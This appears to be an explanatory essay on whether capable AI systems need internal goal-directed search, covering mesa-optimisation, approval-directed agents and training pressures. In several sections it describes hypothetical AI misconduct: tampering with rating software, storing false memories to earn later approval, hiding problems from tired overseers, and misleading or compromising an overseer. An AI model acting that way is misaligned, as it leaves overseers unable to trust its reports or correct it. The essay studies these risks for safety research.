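# Whether Capable AI Behaviour Requires Internal Goal-Directed Optimisation

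## What does it mean for a system to optimise for a goal internally?

Internal goal-directed optimisation is a process inside a system that compares possible actions or plans by their predicted consequences and picks those that best serve a goal the system represents. A chess program does this when it plays out thousands of continuations and chooses the one most likely to end in a win. A thermostat doesn't, because it switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another without predicting how the room will change. AI safety researchers disagree about whether an AI system needs such a process to do difficult work.

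Whether capable AI systems need an internal goal affects how people should build them. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, describes a common worry called the misspecified goal argument, which holds that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to reach its goal, so even a slight mistake in the goal will set it against the people who built it. If capability brings an internal goal with it, developers have to get that goal right. If it does not, safer designs may exist, such as systems that choose each action by whether a user would approve of it and pursue no outcome of their own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, write that developers might be able to stop trained systems from running goal-seeking searches at all, and would then not need to align the goals of those searches.

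### Policies, models and goals

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to the action it takes, however the system computes the rule. Anything that acts has a policy, including a thermostat. Search means generating several candidate actions or plans and evaluating them before choosing one. A world model is information inside a system that can be used to predict the results of actions. A value estimate is a number representing how well things are likely to go from a given situation or after a given action. A goal representation is whatever inside the system determines which outcomes count as success. These parts can occur separately. For example, a flight simulator contains a detailed world model but has no goal.

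Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs rather than its behaviour, because anything, even a brick, behaves as if it were maximising the trivial objective of doing exactly what it does. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search; its human designer searched through possible tools and chose one that holds water. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, may or may not be an optimiser. If training produces a network that is an optimiser, the network is called a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

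The word "explicitly" may make the definition too narrow. Shah argues that many people are goal-directed although their brains contain no ready-made goal that they consult when choosing. If that is right, the definition excludes humans, the main example of mesa-optimisers in Hubinger and colleagues' paper. In that example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced brains that plan for other things. Shah also doubts that search is enough. A program that searches its possible actions for one beginning with the letter A is applying a criterion, but few people would call that criterion a goal. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a coherent objective.

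A looser requirement, which avoids most of the difficulty, is that something inside the system determines which outcomes it plans for, and that changing it would redirect the planning but leave the rest of the system unchanged. The goal need not be stored as a line of code or a single readable number. People probably meet this requirement, and an experimenter can at least try to test whether a given network does.

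### Moving the food

Two robots have to reach food in the north-east corner of a four-by-four grid. The first has a table that lists a move for each of the fifteen other squares, which is north on the eastern edge and east everywhere else. The second has a map of the grid, the goal of reaching the food, and a procedure that lists the routes from its current square, counts their steps and takes the first move of the shortest, choosing east when routes tie. From the south-west corner, both robots go three squares east and then three north. They also take identical paths from every other starting square, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them move.

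Now someone moves the food to the north-west corner and updates the planner's map. From the south-west corner, the planner goes straight north and arrives in three moves. The robot with the table makes the same six moves as before and stops in an empty corner. Shah makes the same point with two programs that play the same perfect game of noughts and crosses, one by searching through the possible continuations and the other by looking up each move in a complete table. If somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the one using the table loses to almost anyone.

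A robot that relied on stored value estimates would fail as well. Suppose it stores, for each move from each square, the number of steps that would remain to the food, and always takes the move with the lowest number. It compares its options using numbers that summarise their consequences, but those numbers measure the distance to the old corner, so the robot has to explore and relearn them before it can find the new one. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of research on decision-making, Dolan and Dayan (2013) explain that stored values in general reflect past rewards and are no longer tied to the outcomes they predict, so only new experience can correct them.

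Passing the test does not prove that a system searches. A robot that senses the direction of the food and steps that way will find it in any corner without comparing routes. It gets stuck only when a wall blocks its path, which the planner would walk around. A bigger table can also pass, because 240 entries, one for each combination of food position and robot position, cover every place the food could be. Walls could stand between neighbouring squares in 24 places, and a table that also covered every arrangement of walls would need about four billion entries, while the planner's procedure would stay the same length. The test therefore reveals more about a system when it includes changes that no simple rule or stored answer is likely to have covered.

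### Habits and goals in animals

Psychologists have long used the same kind of test on animals. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theories treated learning as the strengthening of links between a stimulus and a response. Edward Tolman disagreed, and part of the evidence came from rats that explored a maze with no reward in it. When food was later placed there, as Dolan and Dayan recount, these rats learned to reach it faster than rats new to the maze, which suggested that they had already formed a map. Dolan and Dayan give two conditions for a goal-directed action: it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. The philosophy course notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* compare these conditions to a belief and a desire. In the grid, the two conditions correspond to the planner's map and its goal.

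*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard procedure for distinguishing goal-directed action from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters then pair the pellets with a drug that makes the rat ill, until it develops an aversion to them. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again but deliver no pellets, so it cannot learn during the test that pressing now produces something it dislikes. A rat that was pressing to get the pellets presses less, while a rat that was pressing out of habit carries on, even though it would reject the pellets if offered them.

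The same outward skill can rest on either mechanism, and details of the training help determine which. In one experiment from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a tone was sounding. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned one during only half of the tones stayed goal-directed, even though both groups had the same total number of rewarded presses. Dolan and Dayan report a task designed to separate planning from the use of stored values in people. A blend of the two best explained people's choices, and the balance varied widely from person to person. Whether a system optimises internally may therefore be a question of degree.

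The test can also mislead in the other direction, by making goal-directed behaviour look like habit. In several earlier studies, people ate one food until they were full, and many kept pressing the key that earned it. Two research teams took this as a sign of quickly formed habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of these people still wanted the food. They used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Most of their 107 participants then adjusted their behaviour. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions or to be people for whom the devaluation had worked poorly. The same mistake is possible in the grid. If nobody updates the planner's map, the planner also walks to the old corner, and an observer would mistake it for a table.

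For this reason, researchers also try to look inside AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model, a network trained to predict text, in a grid world much like the one above. The study recovered a coarse map from the model's internal activity, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers dispute the proposed measures for attributing goals to such systems and have not agreed on a reliable method.

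### Whose goal, and for how long?

Discussions of "goal-directed AI" often conflate planning within a task, pursuing a goal that a user supplied, and holding a lasting goal across contexts. A driverless taxi, an example from Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, illustrates the differences. The taxi plans within a task when it works out a route and decides when to brake or change lanes. It pursues a user's goal when it drives to the passenger's destination, which it drops when the next passenger gets in. A lasting goal would persist from one passenger to the next. If a taxi tended to pass the same shop whatever address people gave it, and no passenger or engineer had asked for this, one would start to suspect such a goal.

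Chai and Railton write that operators still specify most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems can choose only sub-goals and how to carry out plans. They add that agency does not require this arrangement, since animals and people also revise their final goals. Some formal work builds the arrangement into its definitions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) treats an agent as a map from a history and a goal to an action, so the goal is an input, much as the location of the food was in the grid.

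*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) grants that recent systems plan, use tools and break tasks into parts, but argues that they depend on outside instructions and cannot maintain goals on their own over long interactions. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes language models as rebuilding their objectives from the latest prompt at each turn. Long assignments complicate this account somewhat, because an agent that works for hours on one instruction has to keep track of the goal throughout. Even then, the goal is the user's and can lapse when the job is done.

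Evidence of planning is therefore weak evidence of a lasting goal. Whether a goal lasts matters for safety because a lasting goal could conflict with the wishes of every user the system serves, and could give the system a reason to prepare for those conflicts in advance. A goal supplied for a single task is easier to replace, but it can still cause harm during the task. For example, a self-driving taxi told only to arrive as fast as possible may drive dangerously.

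### Three senses of "requires"

The claim that capability requires an internal goal can be about logic, about what is practical, or about what training in fact produces.

Capable behaviour does not logically require internal goal-directed optimisation. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) showed this with an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The number of conversations that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, and stores the list in the machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. At each later turn, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject without predicting the effect of a reply or favouring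 one outcome over another. Its only search is a lookup, like finding a name in a phone book. Block concluded that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and extended the argument to a robot with every behavioural capacity that people have.

The table is like the bottle cap in that the optimising happened elsewhere, before the machine was switched on. The programmers had goals when they wrote the replies, and Block credits them with all the intelligence on display. One may cite their goals as an objection, and a similar objection came up in the discussion under Shah's essay. A reply there granted that some goal must pick out the desired behaviour but noted that it need not be inside the AI system.

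Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table with one response for every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so any machine that people could build must use a much shorter procedure to produce answers that nobody stored in it. But a short procedure need not search for ways to reach a goal. The rules of long multiplication, one of Choi's own examples, give correct answers to an unlimited number of problems without comparing plans, and the robot that steps towards the food does something similar on an open grid. The size of the table therefore doesn't settle whether a compact policy for a hard and varied task has to search.

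Whether training produces a system that searches internally depends on the task and the training method. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so training need not produce search there, and that a model which learns the right output for each input independently can never be a mesa-optimiser. They expect training to favour search more strongly as tasks become more diverse. Even where a compact policy could perform a task without searching, training may still produce one that searches because it is easier to find. Developers would then have to worry about an internal goal that the task did not require.

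## How would an act-based system choose its actions?

An act-based agent chooses each action by applying a standard to the action itself, rather than by pursuing a long-term outcome. The best-known design is the approval-directed agent, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. Christiano calls the agent Arthur and its human overseer Hugh. At each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

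Hugh does not normally rate actions, so Arthur has to predict the rating he would give. In the simplest version, Arthur contains a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each possible action, Arthur asks it what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a harder version, Hugh rates some actions and Arthur learns from these examples to predict his ratings of the rest. Christiano came to prefer learning from examples, and wrote in a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, that it turned a speculative scheme into something engineers could build with existing methods.

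In the grid with the food, a robot of this kind would walk to the north-east corner because Hugh, who wants the food fetched, would rate steps in that direction highly. If someone moved the food, Hugh's ratings would change, and a robot that predicted them well would take the new route. It would pass the test that the robot with the table failed, although the goal of reaching the food is Hugh's. The test would not show how the robot predicts the ratings, and the hardest objections to the proposal concern that prediction.

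### The weaker of agent and overseer

Arthur acts well only when Hugh can recognise a good action and Arthur can predict Hugh's judgement. Christiano therefore says that the weaker of these two abilities limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, even when other moves are better. If Hugh would reject a winning queen sacrifice even after long study, Arthur won't play it, however well it understands the position, whereas a program that simply tries to win could.

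Christiano hopes to raise the limit in several ways. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can think for hours about a decision that Arthur makes in a second, and he can use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate much smaller steps. With a chess program, he might judge which continuation it should examine next rather than its final move. The program could end up playing far better than he does, because he would only have to see that each step of the analysis was sensible, not why the final move was good.

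The remaining method uses earlier agents as helpers. Christiano explains in *Approval-directed bootstrapping* that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one that is smarter still. Hugh would consult Arthur while working out his ratings, so as Arthur improved, the judgements it was predicting would improve too.

Hugh needs less knowledge for this than he would need to judge whole futures. Suppose Arthur has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given what Arthur knows, not where it actually is. Christiano concludes that the overseer must know everything the AI system knows, "and nothing more". That is still a lot to ask when the system knows more than any person, and he calls it an open question whether people with AI assistants could keep up.

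Byrnes (2026) argues in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* that an AI system inventing new nanotechnology would consider ideas that no current overseer understands, so a learned imitation of such an overseer could not identify which were worth pursuing. Byrnes also doubts that iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's later method for training a chain of helpers, would work very well. If Byrnes is right, an approval-directed agent could be safe and useful but would be less capable than systems that plan, at least on problems where people cannot tell a promising step from a useless one.

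### A bridge that might collapse

Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. Consequences therefore still matter, but Hugh is the one who weighs them. How he turns his judgement into a number also matters, because Arthur is usually unsure what rating Hugh would give.

Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, because it is the best action unless the bridge is going to collapse. The detour has an expected rating of 0.01. Arthur drives across because the ratings ignore how much worse the other actions are, so a fatal crash and an unnecessary detour both get 0.

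One remedy is to make the ratings reflect the size of the loss. Suppose a safe crossing is rated 1 and a collapse 0, and the loss from taking the detour is a thousandth of the loss from a collapse, so the detour is rated 0.999 whether or not the bridge is sound. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour. With ratings like these, it will do so whenever the loss from the detour is less than 1% of the loss from a collapse.

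The other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Crossing then earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, and the detour gets the 1 even when Hugh can see that the bridge would have held. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking.

If the ratings reflect losses, Arthur makes the same choice as an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability and value, so an observer at the bridge could not tell the two apart. But Arthur gets the values of a safe arrival and a crash by predicting how Hugh would judge them, and it would change its choice if it learned that he judged them differently.

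### Narrow preferences and small errors

Approval-directed agents are one kind of act-based agent, a class Christiano named in *Act based agents*. The class also includes imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer. All three serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done now as a step towards something else.

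Christiano uses chess to show how preferences can be narrower or broader. Someone whose program is choosing a move might think castling looks best. They might also want to keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for their research team and, ultimately, live a fulfilling life. Other preferences are narrower still and concern single steps in the reasoning that produces the move. A system that served the broadest preferences would have reason to do much more than play chess, while one that served the narrowest would leave nearly all the thinking about results to the person. Christiano says it isn't clear where in this range errors become dangerous, or exactly what separates act-based agents from ordinary goal-directed ones.

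Christiano nevertheless expects small errors in act-based agents to be survivable. Even a system with a vague understanding of people can predict that users would not approve of being killed, order it or prefer it. A system whose model of the user is wrong in its details should still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user can then correct the details. He describes the right behaviour as surrounded by a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours that all eventually lead to the same place.

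Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, according to a comment by Christiano on Arbital. He argued that a system learning to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and infer that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replied that any human would find this a comically bad prediction, and that it seems easy to learn that people don't endorse their own deaths. In the same discussion, Ryan Carey argued that small errors may be harmless when a system picks from the kinds of actions people ordinarily take, but that a system that optimises looks for extreme cases, which could be catastrophic. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky deals with harms that are obvious to everyone, but the action with the highest predicted rating out of millions may be one whose harm the system failed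 to predict.

Christiano also expects mistakes in setting up the ratings to make Arthur useless instead of hostile. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would work carelessly, and people would soon notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a worse possibility for systems that learn from real approval. Tired overseers may accept any explanation that reads fluently, and training on their approvals can reinforce the conditions that weakened their judgement. An agent that can predict what they will not inspect can also hide problems from them. This could happen with Arthur too if it learns from examples, because real people have to provide them and, unlike the hypothetical Hugh, they get tired.

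Testing might not find the errors that remain. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see, but they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm in ten years. An AI system that does research and helps redesign itself will also meet conditions that its developers could not test. Suppose it seeks the approval of an imagined overseer. If the overseer stays simple while the system becomes more intelligent, the system may learn to win any argument with it. If the overseer is very detailed, the system may learn its blind spots and avoid only the actions that the overseer would notice.

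### Goals inside the predictor

Christiano thought "probably the most important follow-up question" was whether people could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. To estimate what Hugh would think of a chess move after hours of study, Arthur has to decide which lines to analyse and when to stop. If Arthur picks each calculation because the result will improve its prediction, it is doing internal goal-directed optimisation, even though the goal is only an accurate prediction. Some sceptics go further and argue that any system that can predict people who plan must do some planning itself.

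Christiano answers that Arthur's internal decisions can be approval-directed too. Arthur would analyse a line because Hugh would rate that decision highly, not because Arthur had worked out that the analysis would make the prediction more accurate. If Hugh's judgements are coherent, a series of steps he approves of should produce behaviour he approves of. Christiano thinks the result might even be better than maximising Hugh's ratings. An agent that only maximised ratings would exploit Hugh's mistakes, whereas one that reasoned in ways Hugh approves of would not look for them, because he would not approve of the search.

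This answer could lead to an infinite regress. Arthur has to predict whether Hugh would approve of a calculation before doing it, but that prediction takes further calculation, which would need approval of its own. Christiano replies that the lowest-level steps involve no such judgement in any design. A program moves a number from one part of the processor to another because that is the next instruction, and even a goal-directed program does not check each instruction against its goal. Similarly, a system can follow a simple rule of thumb that somebody chose for its good results without considering those results itself.

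Christiano gives an example from his own programming. One of his functions used a mediocre rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he would choose and trained a model to predict his choice. The model would not have to work out what each method leads to. It would be a small approval-directed part, and Christiano thought such parts were often easier to build than goal-directed ones. One disadvantage he acknowledged is that there is much more data about what leads to what than about what users approve of.

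The reply stops the regress, but it leaves open what happens between the single instruction and the finished action. A system may need a goal to choose which of a thousand lines to analyse, even if it needs none to move a number. Christiano expects the rules of thumb in goal-directed and approval-directed systems to coincide in many cases, "perhaps a majority", because people who are asked what a program should do next often begin with the result they want. Where the rules coincide, both systems would contain the same computation, and the difference would lie in how the designers thought about the system as a whole.

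In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes V(a) for how good Hugh would consider an action a after reflection, and describes two ways to organise the steps inside the agent. Each internal decision i could aim at a final action with a high V(a), or have its own function V<sub>i</sub> that ranks the options available at that point. Christiano prefers separate functions but thinks that aiming at V(a) would also be safe. The agent would be pursuing a goal in order to choose a single action, and V would give a bad action a low score, so the agent would not take it. A faulty way of pursuing goals would therefore have little opportunity to do irreversible harm.

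This is a weaker claim than the one Christiano started with. An agent whose internal steps all aim at a high V(a) is optimising for a goal internally, and its safety depends on keeping that goal confined to one action. Giving each internal step its own function V<sub>i</sub> may not avoid this. He writes that each V<sub>i</sub> has to encode information about the step's consequences, and that if it does so too crudely, the system may end up aiming at V(a) anyway.

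### Is choosing the highest-rated act still maximisation?

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a collection of doubts about the proposal, Rice quotes a reader who asked whether the whole point wasn't to avoid this kind of goal-direction. The question arises because Arthur goes through the possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Christiano discusses this worry in *In defense of maximization*. Approval is only a stand-in for good consequences, and the two are most likely to diverge in extreme cases. The highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In the worst case, merely viewing a proposed action could compromise the overseer's computer and give the system control of the ratings.

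Arthur maximises the rating of its present action. Suppose it can either write a report, which Hugh would rate at 0.9, or tamper with the rating software so that every later action scores 1. Hugh would rate the tampering at 0, so Arthur writes the report. An agent that maximises its total rating over its next 100 actions would tamper, because honest work would earn 100 × 0.9 = 90, while tampering would earn 0 at first and 99 afterwards. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, likewise distinguishes maximising approval of individual actions from planning to maximise approval overall.

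The system still searches when it chooses between the report and the tampering. But Hugh's hypothetical rating is a judgement of the act, not a result of it, so the rating is more like the letter A in Shah's example than like a goal.

The distinction holds only if an action cannot change its own rating. In Christiano's arrangement, Hugh, the overseer, reviews a small fraction of actions before Arthur, the system, carries them out. Arthur picks each action to be the one Hugh would most approve of if it came up for review. Brainwashing Hugh would not improve an action's rating, because he would rate it before being brainwashed. If Hugh enters his ratings afterwards, as he can when Arthur learns from examples, the action may already have changed his judgement. Christiano says that even then Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings, but he concedes that Arthur's predictions depend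 partly on what it expects itself to do.

Reviewing actions in advance does not help when the proposal itself could mislead the overseer. This risk depends on the size of the action, since a single keystroke leaves little room to mislead anybody but a three-paragraph message could contain a very persuasive falsehood. David Lindner of Google DeepMind conceded a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2025), saying that an agent trained on approval can still seek it by bad means within one step. Christiano would have other AI systems help the overseer, for instance by arguing for rival proposals, and would have weaker ones look for flaws in the approval process beforehand. These safeguards might work, but they are needed because the system is still searching for whatever the overseer rates most highly. The objection holds for deception within a single act, but it does not show that Arthur would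 gather power now to earn better ratings later.

Byrnes finds a human parallel in pride. In the example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could later win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but while planning the trick Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and drops the idea. Byrnes takes this as a sign that being guided by imagined approval is compatible with powerful intelligence, but does not claim to know whether it leads to a safe design. The example is weaker evidence that approval can replace internal goals, because Alex still makes plans and predicts where they lead, and Hugh's imagined reaction only influences which plans Alex carries out.

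Training could also make an act-based system take future ratings into account when it handles the present step. In *Optimization and goals*, Christiano imagines a robot with two trained parts. One uses the contents of the robot's memory to choose an action, and the other updates the memory after each observation. Training adjusts both to maximise total approval over many steps. The part that chooses actions cannot plan, because it only matches each state of the memory to the most approved action. The part that updates the memory has to look ahead, since a fact is worth storing only if it will be useful later.

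During training, this does no harm. The robot learns from recordings of what earlier versions did, so nothing it stores can alter events. Once the robot is acting in the world, its memory affects its actions. It might store a false memory that the user asked it to write down some fact. It would write the fact down and get low ratings for a few steps, but many high ones later because it could consult the note. The robot would be planning for future ratings, although its designers meant it to judge each act separately.

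Christiano considered training the robot's memory only for its usefulness on the next step, but he thought it optimistic to hope that such a memory would also be useful over longer periods. The robot could instead update its memory in whatever way people would most approve of. Engineers would then have to work out how it should store its knowledge. He suspected similar problems would often arise when training very intelligent systems without goals, and he could not say whether goal-directed behaviour would emerge before or after human-level performance.

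## Why might training produce a goal-directed search that nobody designed?

Developers choose a neural network's training data and how to score its answers, but they do not write the procedure that produces those answers. The usual training method, gradient descent, makes many small changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in whichever direction improves the score. If an internal search for ways to reach a goal would score well, gradient descent might produce one without anybody intending it. Researchers have argued that this is likely for three reasons: search is a compact way to handle many situations, predicting people may involve reproducing their planning, and long tasks present obstacles that no stored response covers. These arguments support planning within a task more strongly than a goal that persists across tasks.

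### A short procedure in place of many answers

Suppose a network has to find its way through a long maze. It could store the correct turn at every junction, or it could store a general procedure for finding routes, like the planner in the grid. If the maze is long enough, the procedure is shorter than the list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training that favours compact solutions might therefore produce the procedure, even if the network only ever sees one maze.

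They give several reasons to expect training to favour compact networks. Developers sometimes penalise complicated networks directly, and networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without a penalty. A network of limited size also has to use its parameters efficiently to perform well. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the argument for current systems and adds that storing responses directly would take exponentially more parameters as environments became more varied. Formal results on the size of policies make this claim more precise.

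Another version of the argument measures optimisation in bits. If 1,024 possible policies are ranked from best to worst, narrowing them to the best half takes one bit, to the best quarter takes two, and to the single best takes ten, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Guaranteeing a given standard of performance requires a certain number of halvings. Training can do them in advance by selecting a policy, or the trained network can do them while running by selecting a plan.

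Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a simple model. Training supplies P bits, which it has to spread over N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever it runs costs f(x) of the P bits. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Suppose P is 1,000, and a search procedure worth 20 bits costs 600 to build. With ten situations, a network without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits in each, and a network with search gets only 400/10 + 20 = 60. With a hundred situations, the network without search gets 10 bits in each, and the one with search gets 4 + 20 = 24. Search pulls ahead once there are more than f(x)/x = 30 situations. More training does not move that threshold, provided there is enough to pay for the search procedure at all. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in nature, where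 evolution had to fix the responses of plants in advance but gave some animals brains that can work out what to do on the spot.

They call this a toy model. Real situations overlap, so one policy can often serve many of them. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, also objected to treating the cost of search as independent of the environment. Search requires knowledge of the available options and their likely results, and a more varied environment requires more of that knowledge. The reply was that the cost only has to be roughly independent of the environment's variety. If the cost rises nearly as fast as N, search could lose its advantage.

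In the same discussion, one participant claimed that enough rules of thumb could reach any level of performance. Another answered with a game in which a player starts with a random string of text and adds A or B on each of ten turns. After each turn, a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with a new one. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. The scrambling leaves no pattern for a rule of thumb to use. A player who guesses wins about half the time, while one who computes all 1,024 possible endings will almost certainly find a win. The first participant then limited the claim to realistic tasks, but could not define them.

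### Does gradient descent favour short programs?

Ivan Vendrov accepts that search programs are short but argues that gradient descent doesn't select for this kind of shortness. A short program can take a long time to run. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order, which for a long list would take longer than the age of the universe. Programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a calculation of fixed size, which Vendrov illustrates as at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Evaluating a candidate plan takes some of those operations, and the network might do better to use them for a more refined set of rules.

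Hubinger and colleagues had made some of the same points. They expected a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance, and they noted that gradient descent can build a search procedure only if partly built versions already improve the score. They concluded that it was unclear how strongly realistic training would select for search.

The discussion that followed was largely about what counts as search. Vendrov uses the word to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. A commenter replied that this is only the crudest kind, and that a general search process is anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. People facing a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and compare few complete solutions. Vendrov would call that "not very search-like" and pointed out that some methods, such as the standard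 procedure for solving a set of linear equations, find the best answer without considering any other. Another commenter expected trained networks to combine search with learned rules that pick out the few options worth examining.

A network of that mixed kind would still be doing internal goal-directed optimisation, which requires comparing plans by their predicted consequences but does not require thousands of plans. Vendrov's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that networks contain anything like a conventional chess program, but a weaker reason to doubt that they plan.

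Hubinger and colleagues expected search to become more likely in systems that can save intermediate results and return to them. Language models can now do this by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a limit on the number of steps applies to each word they write and not to the whole answer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can produce a search procedure in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The procedure follows one path through a network of connected points until it fails, then backs up and tries another. A transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup> steps ahead, or 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. The proof assumes carefully chosen training examples with the reasoning written out, so it doesn't show that gradient descent will usually find search. *Path Channels and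 Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also reports planning inside a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle.

If the compression argument is sound, it establishes that there is planning within a task, but not how widely the planner's goal applies. The maze procedure is useful because somebody can give it a new maze with a new exit, so its goal can be an input that changes each time. Training could also build a goal into the procedure, possibly the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its developers will not find out which until it meets a blue door. But even an agent that looks for red things in every maze might not seek them anywhere else.

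### Predicting people who plan

A system could also learn to search because of what it has to predict. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style account, notes that a mesa-optimiser can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word. Human-written text is a special case because people plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require the system to contain something like human judgement, including motives for preferring one decision to another.

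Yudkowsky used this line of thought against proposals such as the approval-directed agent, which relies on a predictor of its overseer's judgement. In a forum exchange about act-based and goal-directed systems, Christiano set out the argument as he understood it. People solve hard problems partly by consequentialist reasoning, because they have to choose which strategy to try and what to pay attention to. Some prediction problems may not need this, and Christiano mentions a suggested cutoff: developers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. Predicting an intelligent agent, however, is a clear example of a problem that does seem to need it. A designer who asks for "just" a predictor has therefore not avoided goal-directed reasoning, and if training put it there, the designer will not understand how it works.

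Christiano thought this was mostly right but rejected the conclusions about research that Yudkowsky drew from it. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky expected future techniques to bring new and greater difficulties, and wanted researchers to concentrate on those. Christiano wanted to start with the difficulties of existing methods, because researchers could study them concretely and because the work would matter far more if powerful AI came soon. He also thought Yudkowsky had not properly considered systems that learn by trial and error how to think. And he saw less need to settle the correct theory of decision-making beforehand, because an act-based system could start with a mistaken theory and still end up with a good one by deferring to people who could correct it.

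Even if a predictor has to reproduce planning, modelling a goal-seeker is different from being one. To predict a chess champion's next move, a program may have to search for the best move, but it then only reports that move and does nothing to help the champion win. One reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* doubted that reasoning about optimisation gives a system the ability to optimise, since a system that can reason about photosynthesis cannot photosynthesise. But planning seems closer to arithmetic, where it is hard to predict the answer to a new sum without working it out. Another comment there distinguishes a system that simulates people as a source of information from one that has become a human-like reasoner with human-like goals. Only the second would have goals of its own, and the commenter was unsure how likely training was to produce it.

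Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict existing text, gives the model little push towards goal-directed search. Harris (2026) explains in *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* that the model is scored on its guess at each next word while the words before it stay fixed, so it gets no credit for steering a text towards something easier to predict. Harris calls such training "consequence-blind". A pretrained model can write the speeches of a power-hungry politician, and may have to plan as the politician would, but pretraining does not reward it for gathering power to improve its own predictions.

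Harris expects later training to weaken this protection. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of a whole series of actions and so reinforces each action partly for what it leads to. The effect should grow with the share of training that works this way, the length of the tasks and how much general problem-solving they involve. On very short tasks, an action's later effects matter little, and the system comes closer to judging each action on its own merits, as an act-based agent would.

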